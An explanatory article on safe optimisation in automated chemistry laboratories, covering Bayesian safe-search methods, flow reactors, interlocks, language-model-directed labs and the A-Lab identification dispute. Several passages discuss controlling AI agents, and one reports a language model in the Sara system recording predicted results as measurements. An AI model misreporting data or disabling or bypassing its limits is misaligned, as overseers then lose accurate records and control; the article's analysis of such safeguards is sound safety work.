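Two other results show why the choice of measurement matters. In a reaction that changed colour when it finished, a fixed colour threshold was unreliable because the light in the room varied, so the team used the speed of the colour change instead. The platform's most common critical failure was a broken syringe, which a temperature probe may not reveal, so they used a camera system that looks for anomalies and alerts the operator.

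The platform can also run optimisations, though no optimiser chose the settings for the peroxide run. In one optimisation, a model-based search raised the yield of a newly found reaction from 27% to 49% in 37 experiments. The researchers then widened the permitted ranges, lowering the temperature limit to 0 °C, and the yield reached 77% in 13 more experiments. Some of these were run below the freezing point of the solvent, which a chemist would be unlikely to try but no rule in the software prevented. The missing rule happened to help in this case, but an optimiser would just as readily exploit one that allowed the reaction to run too hot.

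### A few millilitres at a time

A flow reactor passes the mixture through a narrow tube, which limits how much material can react at once. This is valuable for diazo compounds, reactive molecules that chemists use as building blocks but that can decompose violently. A chemist first made one of them, diazoacetonitrile, in 1898, and later attempts to repeat or scale up the process repeatedly ended in violent decomposition (Bošković, Loebbecke and colleagues, 2026, *Safe by Design Flow Technology for Diazoacetonitrile Generation and Direct Conversion*). Even a modest build-up of diazoacetonitrile in a warm or unstirred spot can trigger decomposition.

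Their own process makes the compound continuously and uses it up immediately in a second reaction, in reactors of 3.4 to 10.4 millilitres. With the figures from the earlier example, 10 millilitres of mixture can release at most 2 kJ, compared with 2,000 kJ for a 10-litre vessel. The tube also cools much better, because a tube 1 millimetre across has about 80 times as much surface per litre as a round one-litre flask.

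Vargas, Schwarzer and colleagues (2026), also at Fraunhofer ICT in Germany, combined a small flow reactor with Bayesian optimisation in *Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis*. The computer adjusts the temperature, the pressure, the acid concentration and how long the mixture stays in the reactor, while an infrared instrument follows the reaction. A separate check keeps the measured temperature and pressure within preset limits. For diazoacetonitrile, the search cut the best reaction time from 62 to 21 seconds and improved the objective by 27.3%. For another diazo compound, it found only a narrow range of good acid concentrations, because acid helps the compound both form and decompose. The system found the best conditions for each of three compounds within a few hours.

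The tube's size limits the damage from a badly chosen temperature, because the optimiser can't make the tube bigger. This protection needs no forecast or sensor. It depends on what happens at the end of the tube, though, because a flask that collected the product would gradually become the large vessel the design was meant to avoid. Bošković and colleagues prevent this by consuming the product straight away. Tubes can also block. At higher temperatures, a black solid clogged theirs and raised the pressure, so they avoided those conditions.

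### Putting the safety into the planner

Many processes can't run in a few millilitres, so engineers have also tried to make the planner safer. SafeOpt can spend many trials mapping the edge of the safe set, including parts irrelevant to the best setting. To avoid this, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) proposed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration) in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. An ordinary optimiser that ignores safety suggests settings, and GoOSE checks them one at a time.

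Suppose the ordinary optimiser suggests candidate B from the earlier example. B's upper bound of 106 °C is over the 100 °C limit, so GoOSE doesn't run it. But its lower bound is 74 °C, so B may still be safe. GoOSE therefore runs trials that are already in the safe set and informative about B, such as A. If B's upper bound falls below 100 °C, GoOSE runs B. If safe trials can't establish whether B is safe, GoOSE removes B from the list and the optimiser suggests something else. GoOSE runs no trials on C unless the optimiser suggests C or C can help establish whether another candidate is safe.

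GoOSE needed considerably fewer trials than earlier methods in the tests by Turchetta and colleagues. It makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt, so it fails in the same way if the surrogate is overconfident. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports a version running on a real precision-motion system for making semiconductors, with varying loads. The evidence for chemical processes comes mostly from simulations.

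In *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*, Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025) compared four methods on the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard simulated plant. Besides SafeOpt and GoOSE, they tested Gaussian processes with trust regions, which limit the size of each step, and StableOpt, which looks for settings that stay good when something disturbs them. They found that SafeOpt and GoOSE are poorly suited to continuous processes because both choose from a finite list of settings. The list was manageable for the quadrotor's two gains, but twelve variables with 100 values each would make 10²⁴ combinations.

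Lee and del Rio Chanona also object that SafeOpt, GoOSE and StableOpt can't handle several safety constraints at once. This is true of the original SafeOpt but not of the extended version. Handling several constraints matters for a reactor because temperature and pressure both need limits.

Searching for the edge of the safe set can itself lead to violations. In tests described in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020), SafeOpt with tuned model parameters broke the limits more often than an ordinary constrained search, because it kept testing close to them even though the best setting was far away. Holding the model parameters fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search. For the real machine, a motor-driven axis, the researchers chose the ordinary search and added separate safety measures.

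### Small steps with an approximate model

Engineers usually have some model of their plant, even if it is wrong in places. Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, use such a model as a starting point and let measurements correct it:

plant(x) = s × model(x) + correction(x)

The number s rescales the model's prediction, and a Gaussian process learns the correction from the real plant. The computer may only choose settings within a trust region around the current one. After each trial, it compares the actual improvement with the predicted improvement. It shrinks the region if the prediction was poor, and expands it if the prediction was good and the step was the largest allowed. After a violation, the plant returns to its previous setting.

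The safety margin is also wider than SafeOpt's usual two standard deviations. If α is the accepted chance of a violation, the margin is √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations, which is 3 for a 10% chance and about 10 for a 1% chance. This margin works for forecasts of any shape, not only bell curves, as long as the mean and standard deviation are right. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the curve x sin x to show that a Gaussian process can be badly wrong far from its data, even with error bars ten standard deviations wide, which is why they added the trust region.

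They tested the method on a simulated tank of cyanobacteria that produce a blue pigment. The computer had to choose 12 settings for the light and the nitrate feed, using an approximate model that ignored how too much light slows growth. Of the four versions compared, the full method had the fewest violations. Without the trust region, the search reached high yields quickly, but it was overconfident and often broke the limits. The version without the approximate model had fewer violations than the one without the trust region, but improved much more slowly.

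Returning to the previous setting is a sensible response to a batch with too much nitrate, but it doesn't help after a thermal runaway, which may have destroyed the reactor.

The safe region can also move during the search, for example as deposits build up on a cooling surface. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* adds time to the surrogate, so that old measurements gradually count for less. The method therefore doesn't assume that a setting is still safe because it was safe last month, but someone still has to specify how fast the plant can change. The paper's case study involves gas compressors.

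### An 80% cut in simulated violations

A planned facility at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre will produce beams of radioactive ions. Its operators will have to adjust eight voltages without letting the beam hit the surrounding equipment and contaminate it. The instruments detect only whether the beam arrived, so operators can't distinguish a beam that narrowly missed the equipment from one that passed well clear of it.

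*Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap with a simulation. When the beam arrives, the computer looks up how close the simulated beam came to the wall and gives that number to the surrogate. In 50 searches of 80 trials each, the median number of violations was 2, compared with 10 and 11.5 for two methods that learned only from pass or fail. The reported cut of about 80% comes from these figures.

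All these trials were simulated because the facility was not yet operating. In the main test, the same simulation supplied the distances and stood in for the real beamline. Ramos Garces and colleagues then made the two differ. With moderate differences, their method still had the fewest violations. With a large difference, its median was 10 violations, compared with 9.5 and 12 for the other methods. The worst quarter of its searches had at least 21 violations, compared with 15 and 17 for the others, so in those searches using a very inaccurate simulation was worse than using none.

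*A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) cites the 80% as the effect of applying safe Bayesian optimisation, but the two methods with more violations were also versions of safe Bayesian optimisation. Even with a perfect simulation, only 16% of the searches had no violations. SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't cover pass-or-fail constraints, because they jump between two values.

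### When the planner and the interlock fail together

Ramos Garces and colleagues recommend their method for finding good settings "without frequent safety interlock triggers", so they expect the facility to have interlocks too. The planner makes violations rarer, and the interlock is there to stop the rest. If a search causes two violations and the interlock fails one time in 100, about one search in 50 will have a violation that nothing stops.

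This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but they may have a common cause. For example, the planner and the interlock may use the same temperature probe. If it reads 10 °C too low, the surrogate underestimates every peak, so the planner proposes hotter trials, and the interlock trips only when the true temperature is 10 °C above its limit. The Glasgow waiting rule needs no surrogate, but it runs in the same software as the recipe, so a crash could disable both. A second probe wired directly to the heater's power supply would avoid both problems.

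An interlock compares a measurement with a fixed limit, so it works however wrong the optimiser's model is. But it protects only against hazards that its measurement detects, and only if it can act in time. In the oxidation example, stopping the pump at 75 °C kept the mixture below 100 °C when 10% of the reagent was unreacted, but not when 40% was. The interlock can't undo a build-up of reagent, but the planner can help by avoiding conditions that cause one.

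Interlocks can also distort the data that the planner learns from. If a trial stops at 75 °C, the highest recorded temperature may be 76 °C, although the reaction would have reached 116 °C without the interruption. A surrogate that takes 76 °C as the peak will learn that these settings are safe. The computer should record that the peak would have been at least 76 °C, or count the trial as a violation. Waiting steps cause a similar problem because they make the addition slower than the optimiser chose.

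Engineers can also put a feedback controller between the two layers. The optimiser then chooses only the target temperature, and the controller adjusts the cooling to hold it. A poor choice usually results in a low yield rather than an uncontrolled temperature rise, as long as the cooling has spare capacity.

### An interlock for an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent updates customer records, and its operator wants it to stop if it changes more than 50 in an hour. The database should count the changes, since an agent that is wrong about what it is doing will also misreport it. The agent also must not be able to switch off the component that blocks further changes, or raise the limit, to finish its task.

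The operator also has to know what happens when the agent stops. In many reactions the chemist can stop the pump and cool the flask, but an agent halted while moving files between two servers may leave both copies incomplete. Work the agent has already set in motion can also continue after it stops, just as unreacted reagent can keep reacting after the pump is off. If the agent has scheduled 1,000 emails, they will still go out, so the interlock has to control outgoing mail as well.

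A limit of 50 records applies regardless of which records they are. It would stop a harmless correction of 60 misspelt addresses but allow the deletion of one record that a hospital needs that afternoon. As with the heating step in Glasgow, somebody has to think of the right measurement before the harm occurs, and many kinds of harm can't be measured as directly as temperature.

The small flow reactor may be easier to imitate with AI agents. An operator can give an agent a €50 spending limit or access to only one customer's records, which limits some kinds of damage without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. The limit has to apply to the total across all copies of the agent, just as a flow reactor is safe only if the product doesn't collect at the end of the tube. It also offers little protection against harms that a small action can cause, such as sending an email that contains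 a password.

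## Chemistry laboratories directed by language models

In the searches described so far, chemists listed the possible reaction conditions and an algorithm chose among them. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can also suggest which conditions to list or which reaction to work on. It can draw on what chemists have published about a solvent or a catalyst, which a Gaussian process can't. But its uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and methods like SafeOpt need reliable error bars to decide what is safe to try.

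### From a prompt to 10,080 reactions

In March 2026 OpenAI connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system with an automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the goal was simply to improve one of several important types of reaction. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* explains that chemists asked the model whether a general strategy could improve a given type. GPT-5.4 generated thousands of proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and practicality. Chemists read the highest-ranked proposals and picked four to test in the laboratory.

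The most promising of the four concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which forms the carbon–nitrogen bonds common in medicines. It gives low yields when the nitrogen comes from a primary sulfonamide. In their preprint on the project, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the sulfonamide's weak reactivity and the breakdown of the other ingredient, a boronic acid. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

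Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions and ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, each on a microlitre scale. TEMPO stood out among ten oxidants. After analysing the first round, the system proposed a narrower second round, in which a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked almost as well.

Under the best conditions, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, so most combinations still yielded 30% or less. Chemists then repeated 14 pairs of starting materials by hand on a larger scale. The yield improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. If the additive had no effect and each pair was equally likely to do better or worse, 11 or more would improve only about 3% of the time. Four outside experts reviewed the preprint, but independent laboratories had not yet replicated the result when OpenAI announced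 it.

Of the other three proposals, experiments supported two and refuted one. Three successes out of four is a good record, but it reflects both GPT-5.4's proposals and the chemists' choice of which ones to test.

In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, the project's leader at Molecule.one, adds that the system initially rated TEMPO unlikely to raise yields. It included TEMPO mainly to learn how the reaction works. With fewer experiments available, it would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery.

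TEMPO resembles candidate C in the earlier worked example, which was unlikely to be the best option but had a very uncertain prediction. A chemist with one vial would rarely choose C, but a laboratory with room for 5,000 reactions per round can run it alongside A and B. sjastrzebski expects cheap experiments to make scientists less conservative in general. That makes sense when a failed trial wastes a few microlitres. If a trial could injure someone, having room for 5,000 would not justify including those with the most uncertain predictions.

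### What the chemists decided

OpenAI calls the project near-autonomous because people still made important decisions. They wrote the prompts and intervened after each of three rounds of proposals. After the first round, for example, they told the model to choose a fixed range of starting materials. They also corrected the experimental plans, helped prepare the reagents and did the final checks by hand.

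The chemists' largest correction was to remove the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO). The plan included stronger oxidants for comparison with TEMPO, and the chemists were concerned that these could react with DMSO. OpenAI doesn't say whether they feared an accident or just spoiled results. The final recipe, shown in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, uses the solvents DMA and diglyme instead.

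The concern was about a combination of ingredients, one of which was in the plan only as a comparison. A reviewer who looked only at the main idea, adding TEMPO, would have missed it. Minerva could have excluded such a pair automatically, but only if somebody had already written the rule. Here the chemists noticed the problem while reading a machine-generated plan. OpenAI doesn't report how many other problems they found, or whether Maria would have caught this one without them, so the case shows that review can help but not how often it is needed.

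### An agent that can only make requests

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto gave a language model a smaller job with stricter limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes an agent that chooses which samples to measure. The samples came from a reaction that turns p-toluidine into an orange-type azo dye. There were 28 in total, covering six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

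The agent proposed this set of experiments, chemists reviewed it, and people filled the plate by hand. After the reactions finished, the agent chose which wells to analyse with an instrument that separates each mixture and identifies the molecules by mass. A poor choice at this stage wastes instrument time but can't cause a dangerous reaction.

Before the agent starts, a researcher approves the objective, the measurement method, the sample volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. The researcher must also switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent then works without asking for further approval, but it can't operate the instrument directly. It sends each request to laboratory software, which runs the request only if it is within the approved limits.

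During the real campaign the agent made 465 calls to its tools, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

- One was an injection request before the researcher had given permission to act.
- Two were attempts to create a campaign that already existed.
- Six repeated an earlier request or asked for a well that was already in the queue.
- Three came when the instrument was in use or its queue was full.

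The checks therefore worked on a real instrument, although every problem they caught was administrative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't detect whether a proposed experiment is hazardous, and suggest adding a separate AI agent for chemical safety. The researchers never had to use the emergency stop, so its performance in a real campaign is unknown.

One limit, the maximum number of injections, was easy to get around. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 to 30. The software had no procedure for changing an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. This did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But people will sometimes have good reasons to change a limit, and if there is no official way to do it, they will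 find an unofficial one that an agent might also find.

### Seven injections instead of 14.5

The team eventually measured every well, so they could replay the search, much as the chemists in the palladium game searched a set of known yields. The agent, this time running on Claude Opus 5, saw a well's result only after choosing that well. It typically reached the best condition, the largest amount of potassium permanganate, at about the seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. In the 23 replays, the agent never identified the best condition when limited to one or two injections. It succeeded in two of the three replays with a limit of four, and in every replay with a limit of eight or more.

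Random order is a weak baseline. Skipping the four controls would lower its average to 12.5. A rule that began with the largest amount of each oxidant would have reached the best well by the sixth injection at the latest, though that rule is easier to think of after seeing the results. Liu and colleagues point out that fixed schedules and Bayesian optimisation could also exploit the layout of the plate, but leave that comparison for later. The replays show that the agent can choose sensibly, but not that it chooses better than chemists' existing methods.

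The limit also affected how the agent searched. When it was allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection, despite instructions to minimise injections. Only one replay used this limit, so the result may not be typical. If the pattern holds, a generous limit on an AI agent's actions could lead it to choose them less carefully.

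### Combining a language model with a Gaussian process

A language model can suggest an oxidant that nobody listed, which a Gaussian process can't do. It can also give a probability that its suggestion will work, but *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such probabilities were poorly calibrated. For example, outcomes that a poorly calibrated model rates as 90% likely might happen only 70% of the time.

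The error bars of a Gaussian process can also be wrong, as the tests of SafeOpt showed, but mathematicians have proved that they hold under certain conditions. No comparable result covers a language model's prediction that candidate C is safe. The conformal method described earlier could still limit the rate of violations, provided the laboratory has safe settings to return to.

Brunzema and colleagues combine a language model with Bayesian optimisation in a system called Sara. The language model reads a description of the problem and decides what to try next. Before each trial it can query a Gaussian process for predictions or suggestions, narrow the search range, or change the acquisition function. It can accept, adjust or ignore the suggestions.

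They tested Sara on four simulated reactions with six variables, including temperature, time and the share of water in the solvent. The simulated yield is a product of seven factors:

yield = maximum × f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

Each factor is at most 1 and equals 1 under the best conditions. Because the factors multiply, being slightly wrong about every condition greatly reduces the yield. If all seven factors are 0.7, the yield is only about 8% of the maximum. A rough idea of the right conditions therefore helps a lot at the start.

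The table shows how far the best yield found fell below the best possible yield, in percentage points. Each figure is the median of ten searches of 40 trials each. Ax is a standard Bayesian optimiser without a language model, and LLAMBO uses a language model without a Gaussian process.

| Simulated reaction | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | Sara with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
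| Mizoroki–Heck | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grignard | 7.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

LLAMBO started well because the description named the reaction, but it then stopped improving. Ax improved steadily but had to find the right region by itself. Sara started in a good region and used the Gaussian process to refine the conditions. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the description, Sara did about as well as Ax.

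The simulations favour a model with textbook knowledge because the researchers placed the best conditions where a textbook would put them. The Grignard reaction, for instance, works best at 5 °C without water. The TEMPO case was an exception, because the model had doubted the additive that proved useful. The simulated reactions also contain no hazards, so Sara's results are evidence about efficiency, not safety.

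Before Sara could run a dangerous process, the way it records data would need to change. In early experiments, the language model occasionally recorded a predicted result as if it were a measurement. Brunzema and colleagues added an instruction against this and found it effective, but an instruction is weak protection for the safe set, which only real measurements should enlarge. The instrument could instead write its readings directly into the data, where the language model couldn't edit them.

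Sara can also change the constraints in the middle of a search. In one demonstration, a person first asked it to find the best model within a fixed computing budget, and later asked for the whole trade-off between model quality and computing. Sara turned the computing limit into a second objective and continued from the existing data. This is useful when the limit is a preference about how much computing to use, but a temperature limit that protects people should be outside the agent's control, as the limits in Toronto were meant to be.

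### Seeing the hazard in the picture

A language model could also help with safety by recognising dangers that nobody has written a rule for. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. The researchers recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, using cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Some tasks are harmless, while others require the model to check something, stop and alert a person, or refuse.

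In the first part of the test, models answer 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the second, they list the unsafe things they see, explain the danger and write a plan. The safety score averages ten measures from the second part. The last column below shows how often each model rated the danger too low on tasks with moderate or high risk.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | Danger rated too low (%) |
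|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the best safety score of the 25 models in the main results, but it scored more than 30 points below the people. The model o3 did best on the multiple-choice questions but underestimated almost half of the more serious dangers. A laboratory that chose its AI system by a written safety exam could therefore pick the wrong one. Sun and colleagues also found that the models gave too little attention to transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a chemistry laboratory.

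The safety score may exaggerate the gap, because several of the ten measures compare a model's list of hazards with the annotators' list, so a model loses points for using different categories as well as for missing a danger. GPT-5.2's plans scored 86.6% for being workable and safe, close to the 88.4% for people. But another language model judged the plans, and Sun and colleagues consider it too lenient. Only half of GPT-5.2's plans agreed with the experts' plans. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

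No robot acted on the answers, so the test measures whether models recognise hazards, not how many accidents they would cause. Gemini 3 Pro underestimated danger least often, but still did so in more than a fifth of the riskier tasks. That makes it good enough to check for hazards a chemist might have overlooked, but not to be the only safeguard.

### Safety layers that are still proposals

*Safe-SDL* (2026) assumes that language models will sometimes issue commands that are grammatically correct but physically dangerous. It proposes several layers of protection between the model and the equipment. The outermost layer sets limits on the laboratory's operation, such as maximum temperatures and forbidden combinations of chemicals.

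Another layer, called a control barrier function, adjusts commands while the equipment is running. Suppose the limit is 100 °C and T is the current temperature. A simple version of the rule is

heating rate ≤ γ × (100 − T)

where γ sets how cautiously the controller approaches the limit. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 2 °C per minute at 80 °C, but only by 0.5 °C per minute at 95 °C. If the language model asks for 5 °C per minute at 80 °C, the controller allows 2, the closest permitted value. A temperature interlock waits until the reading reaches its limit, whereas this rule slows the heating earlier. It relies on the controller being able to hold the temperature back, which may be impossible once a reaction has started to run away.

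*Safe-SDL* also proposes a fixed sequence for every operation. The software reserves the equipment, reads the sensors and simulates the operation, and the hardware moves only if the simulation stays within the limits. Afterwards the sensors confirm the result. In the paper's main example, a language model tries to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the model then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes.

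The paper presents this example as a real intervention but doesn't identify the reaction. One success also can't show how often the simulation would miss a spike. To predict a spike, the simulation would need to include the reaction that causes it, and the surge of heat in the Glasgow experiment came at a step that no rule covered. The other support for *Safe-SDL* is mainly mathematical arguments, descriptions of other groups' systems and benchmarks in which language models missed hazards. The benchmarks are good evidence that models need outside checks, but they don't test the paper's proposed checks. The Toronto system's checks, by contrast, ran on a real instrument, but they covered no chemical dangers.

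*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory gain autonomy gradually, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident. Hundreds of operations are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. A system with a 1% chance of an accident per operation would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 operations without an accident. With a 0.1% chance per operation, it would have about a 74% chance, and would then run thousands more operations with less supervision.

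### What human approval costs

The strongest reason to keep people in the process is that they catch different problems than the models do. The chemists removed DMSO from Maria's plan, and the people in *LABSHIELD* underestimated far fewer dangers than any model. *Safe-SDL* also lists incidents from automated laboratories, such as heat surges under conditions that an AI system recommended and mix-ups that combined incompatible chemicals, but it gives no figures for how often they happen.

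How long approval takes depends mostly on what people approve. If a chemist spent one minute on each of Maria's 10,080 reactions, the review would take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour working days. Reviewing the plan for each round is much faster, because the reactions are combinations of a limited set of ingredients. A single decision to remove one solvent covered every well that would have contained it.

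In Toronto, the longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed approval, someone would have had to stay near the screen or the instrument would have stood idle. Approving the whole campaign once avoided this and carried little risk, because the wells were already filled and the reactions had finished.

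It is hard to tell how much human review slows a whole project. The work with GPT-5.4 took three months from the first prompt to reach the outside experts, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of that time the chemists' decisions took. In *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, Molecule.one reports a project with Google DeepMind that invented and confirmed a new chemical process in 31 days. The work was again only "near-autonomous", so a fast project can still involve people.

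Asking people for more approvals doesn't always make a laboratory safer. *Safe-SDL* warns that people become less attentive when they have to monitor too much information. The people in *LABSHIELD* assessed one scene at a time for a test, which is easier than approving the hundredth request of the day. It is better to require approval only for new ingredients, larger volumes and changes to the limits.

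Approving trials in groups works only if every trial in the group carries a similar risk. The 28 wells in Toronto met this condition, and so did most of Maria's once the DMSO was gone. The condition is harder to meet for an agent on a computer, because a single permission to edit files can allow it both to correct a spelling mistake and to erase a year's accounts.

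## When a laboratory misreads its own results

Every search described so far learns from measurements, such as yields from chromatography or temperatures from a probe in the flask. Chemistry looks like a good model for AI systems partly because a reaction ends and leaves something to measure, but a dispute that began in 2023 showed that a laboratory can measure its product and still misidentify it.

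The laboratory was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and Fei, 2023), published in *Nature*, presented its first campaign. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team said the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

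### How the A-Lab made and identified its powders

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with stabilities calculated by computer. The team looked for compounds that should be stable and survive in air, and that were absent from several collections of known materials. The corrected version of the paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports the results.

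A model trained on about 33,000 published recipes looked for known materials similar to each target and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed the temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried the mixture and heated it in a furnace for four hours. They then ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes.

The instrument does not measure a yield. It records the angles at which the powder reflects X-rays strongly, and these depend on the spacing between layers of atoms:

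λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the spacing between the layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder that contains several crystalline compounds, or phases, produces a single pattern that combines the peaks of all of them. To identify the phases from the peaks, the A-Lab used 100 variants of a neural network, which voted on what was present. Another program then performed a Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern that a proposed mixture would produce and adjusted the mixture until this pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. The result included each phase's share of the powder's weight.

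If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab moved on to the next target. Otherwise an algorithm called ARROWS3, which does not use a Gaussian process, chose new starting powders. ARROWS3 assumes that solids react two at a time, records what each pair produced, and avoids routes through compounds so stable that little energy remains to drive the final step. It also skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from earlier ones, which cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80% for some targets.

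The X-ray interpretation therefore determined when to stop and what to try next. A misidentified intermediate would stay in the records and could rule out good recipes for other targets. Szymanski and colleagues argue that the automated analysis is generally reliable in identifying the main phase in a sample, which matters most for these decisions. They do not report how often a wrong entry misled the search.

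### A second look at the X-ray patterns

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed out on social media that the analysis had serious problems. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full review, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 products, including two that people helped make by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's samples. Seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the other 36.

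| Problem | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the product is ordered | 24 |
| The product is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel, titanium and oxygen, the magnesium and nickel atoms have separate, fixed positions, while in a disordered one they are scattered at random over the same positions. Ordered crystals are much easier to simulate, and the Materials Project contains only those. Many of its predictions were therefore ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form.

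X-rays often cannot distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of a compound, especially if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. For MgTi₂NiO₆, Leeman and colleagues could explain the pattern with a known disordered compound and 2% nickel oxide. Five other products were probably disordered compounds, related to the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had described in the 1980s. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the ordered version would have had an extra peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so no analysis of them could have shown which version the lab had made.

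Leeman and colleagues also object to the way the A-Lab tested its claims. Showing that a new compound fits the diffraction pattern is not enough, they argue, because known compounds may fit it equally well and would then be the better explanation. They accept that the A-Lab may have made three of its targets, a success rate of 5%, but other chemists had already reported all three. They conclude that the campaign discovered no new materials.

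They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs instead of using the original data files, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. For many products they showed that a known material could explain the pattern, which undermines a claim of discovery but does not prove that the target was absent.

### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted further data to support the results and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what the best human could do.

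*Nature* later published *Author Correction*, which the chemistry press covered in January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, then reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. *Nature* had reviewers assess the new analysis. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. These are not the same 36 products as in the table above.

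Much of the remaining gap between 36 successes and no discoveries comes from different definitions of success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is either the ordered version or a partly disordered one, whereas Leeman and colleagues asked for evidence of the ordered compound that the database had predicted. Because the A-Lab can meet the first standard by making a material that chemists have known for decades, that standard is a poor test of discovery, though a fair test of whether the lab can devise a recipe without having seen one.

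The A-Lab was still running in June 2026, when Sisson (2026) wrote in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that it worked roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. He took the correction as a sign that people still have to verify and interpret the results.

The analysis has also improved. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the original paper, wrote software called Dara that searches through combinations of known phases and reports every combination that fits well. It can therefore report that a pattern has two explanations, which the first analysis failed to do. On 20 mixtures whose ingredients the researchers had weighed out themselves, Dara identified every phase correctly from eight-minute scans, while a commercial program called Jade got 18 right.

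They then tested 20 products of real reactions whose true composition nobody knew. Dara accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns and Jade in 7. A human expert managed 16 but had Dara's suggestions to work from, so the two results are not fully independent. An analysis can also explain every peak and still be wrong, as the A-Lab dispute had shown.

### The powder stays the same, but the number can change

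The dispute supports the idea that chemical results can be checked. Two groups re-examined the X-ray patterns months or years later without having to repeat a synthesis. Further work on the same patterns is unlikely to help with the four inconclusive compounds, but a different instrument might. If the powders still exist, a chemist could measure which elements are in each phase, or use neutrons, which can distinguish some elements that X-rays cannot.

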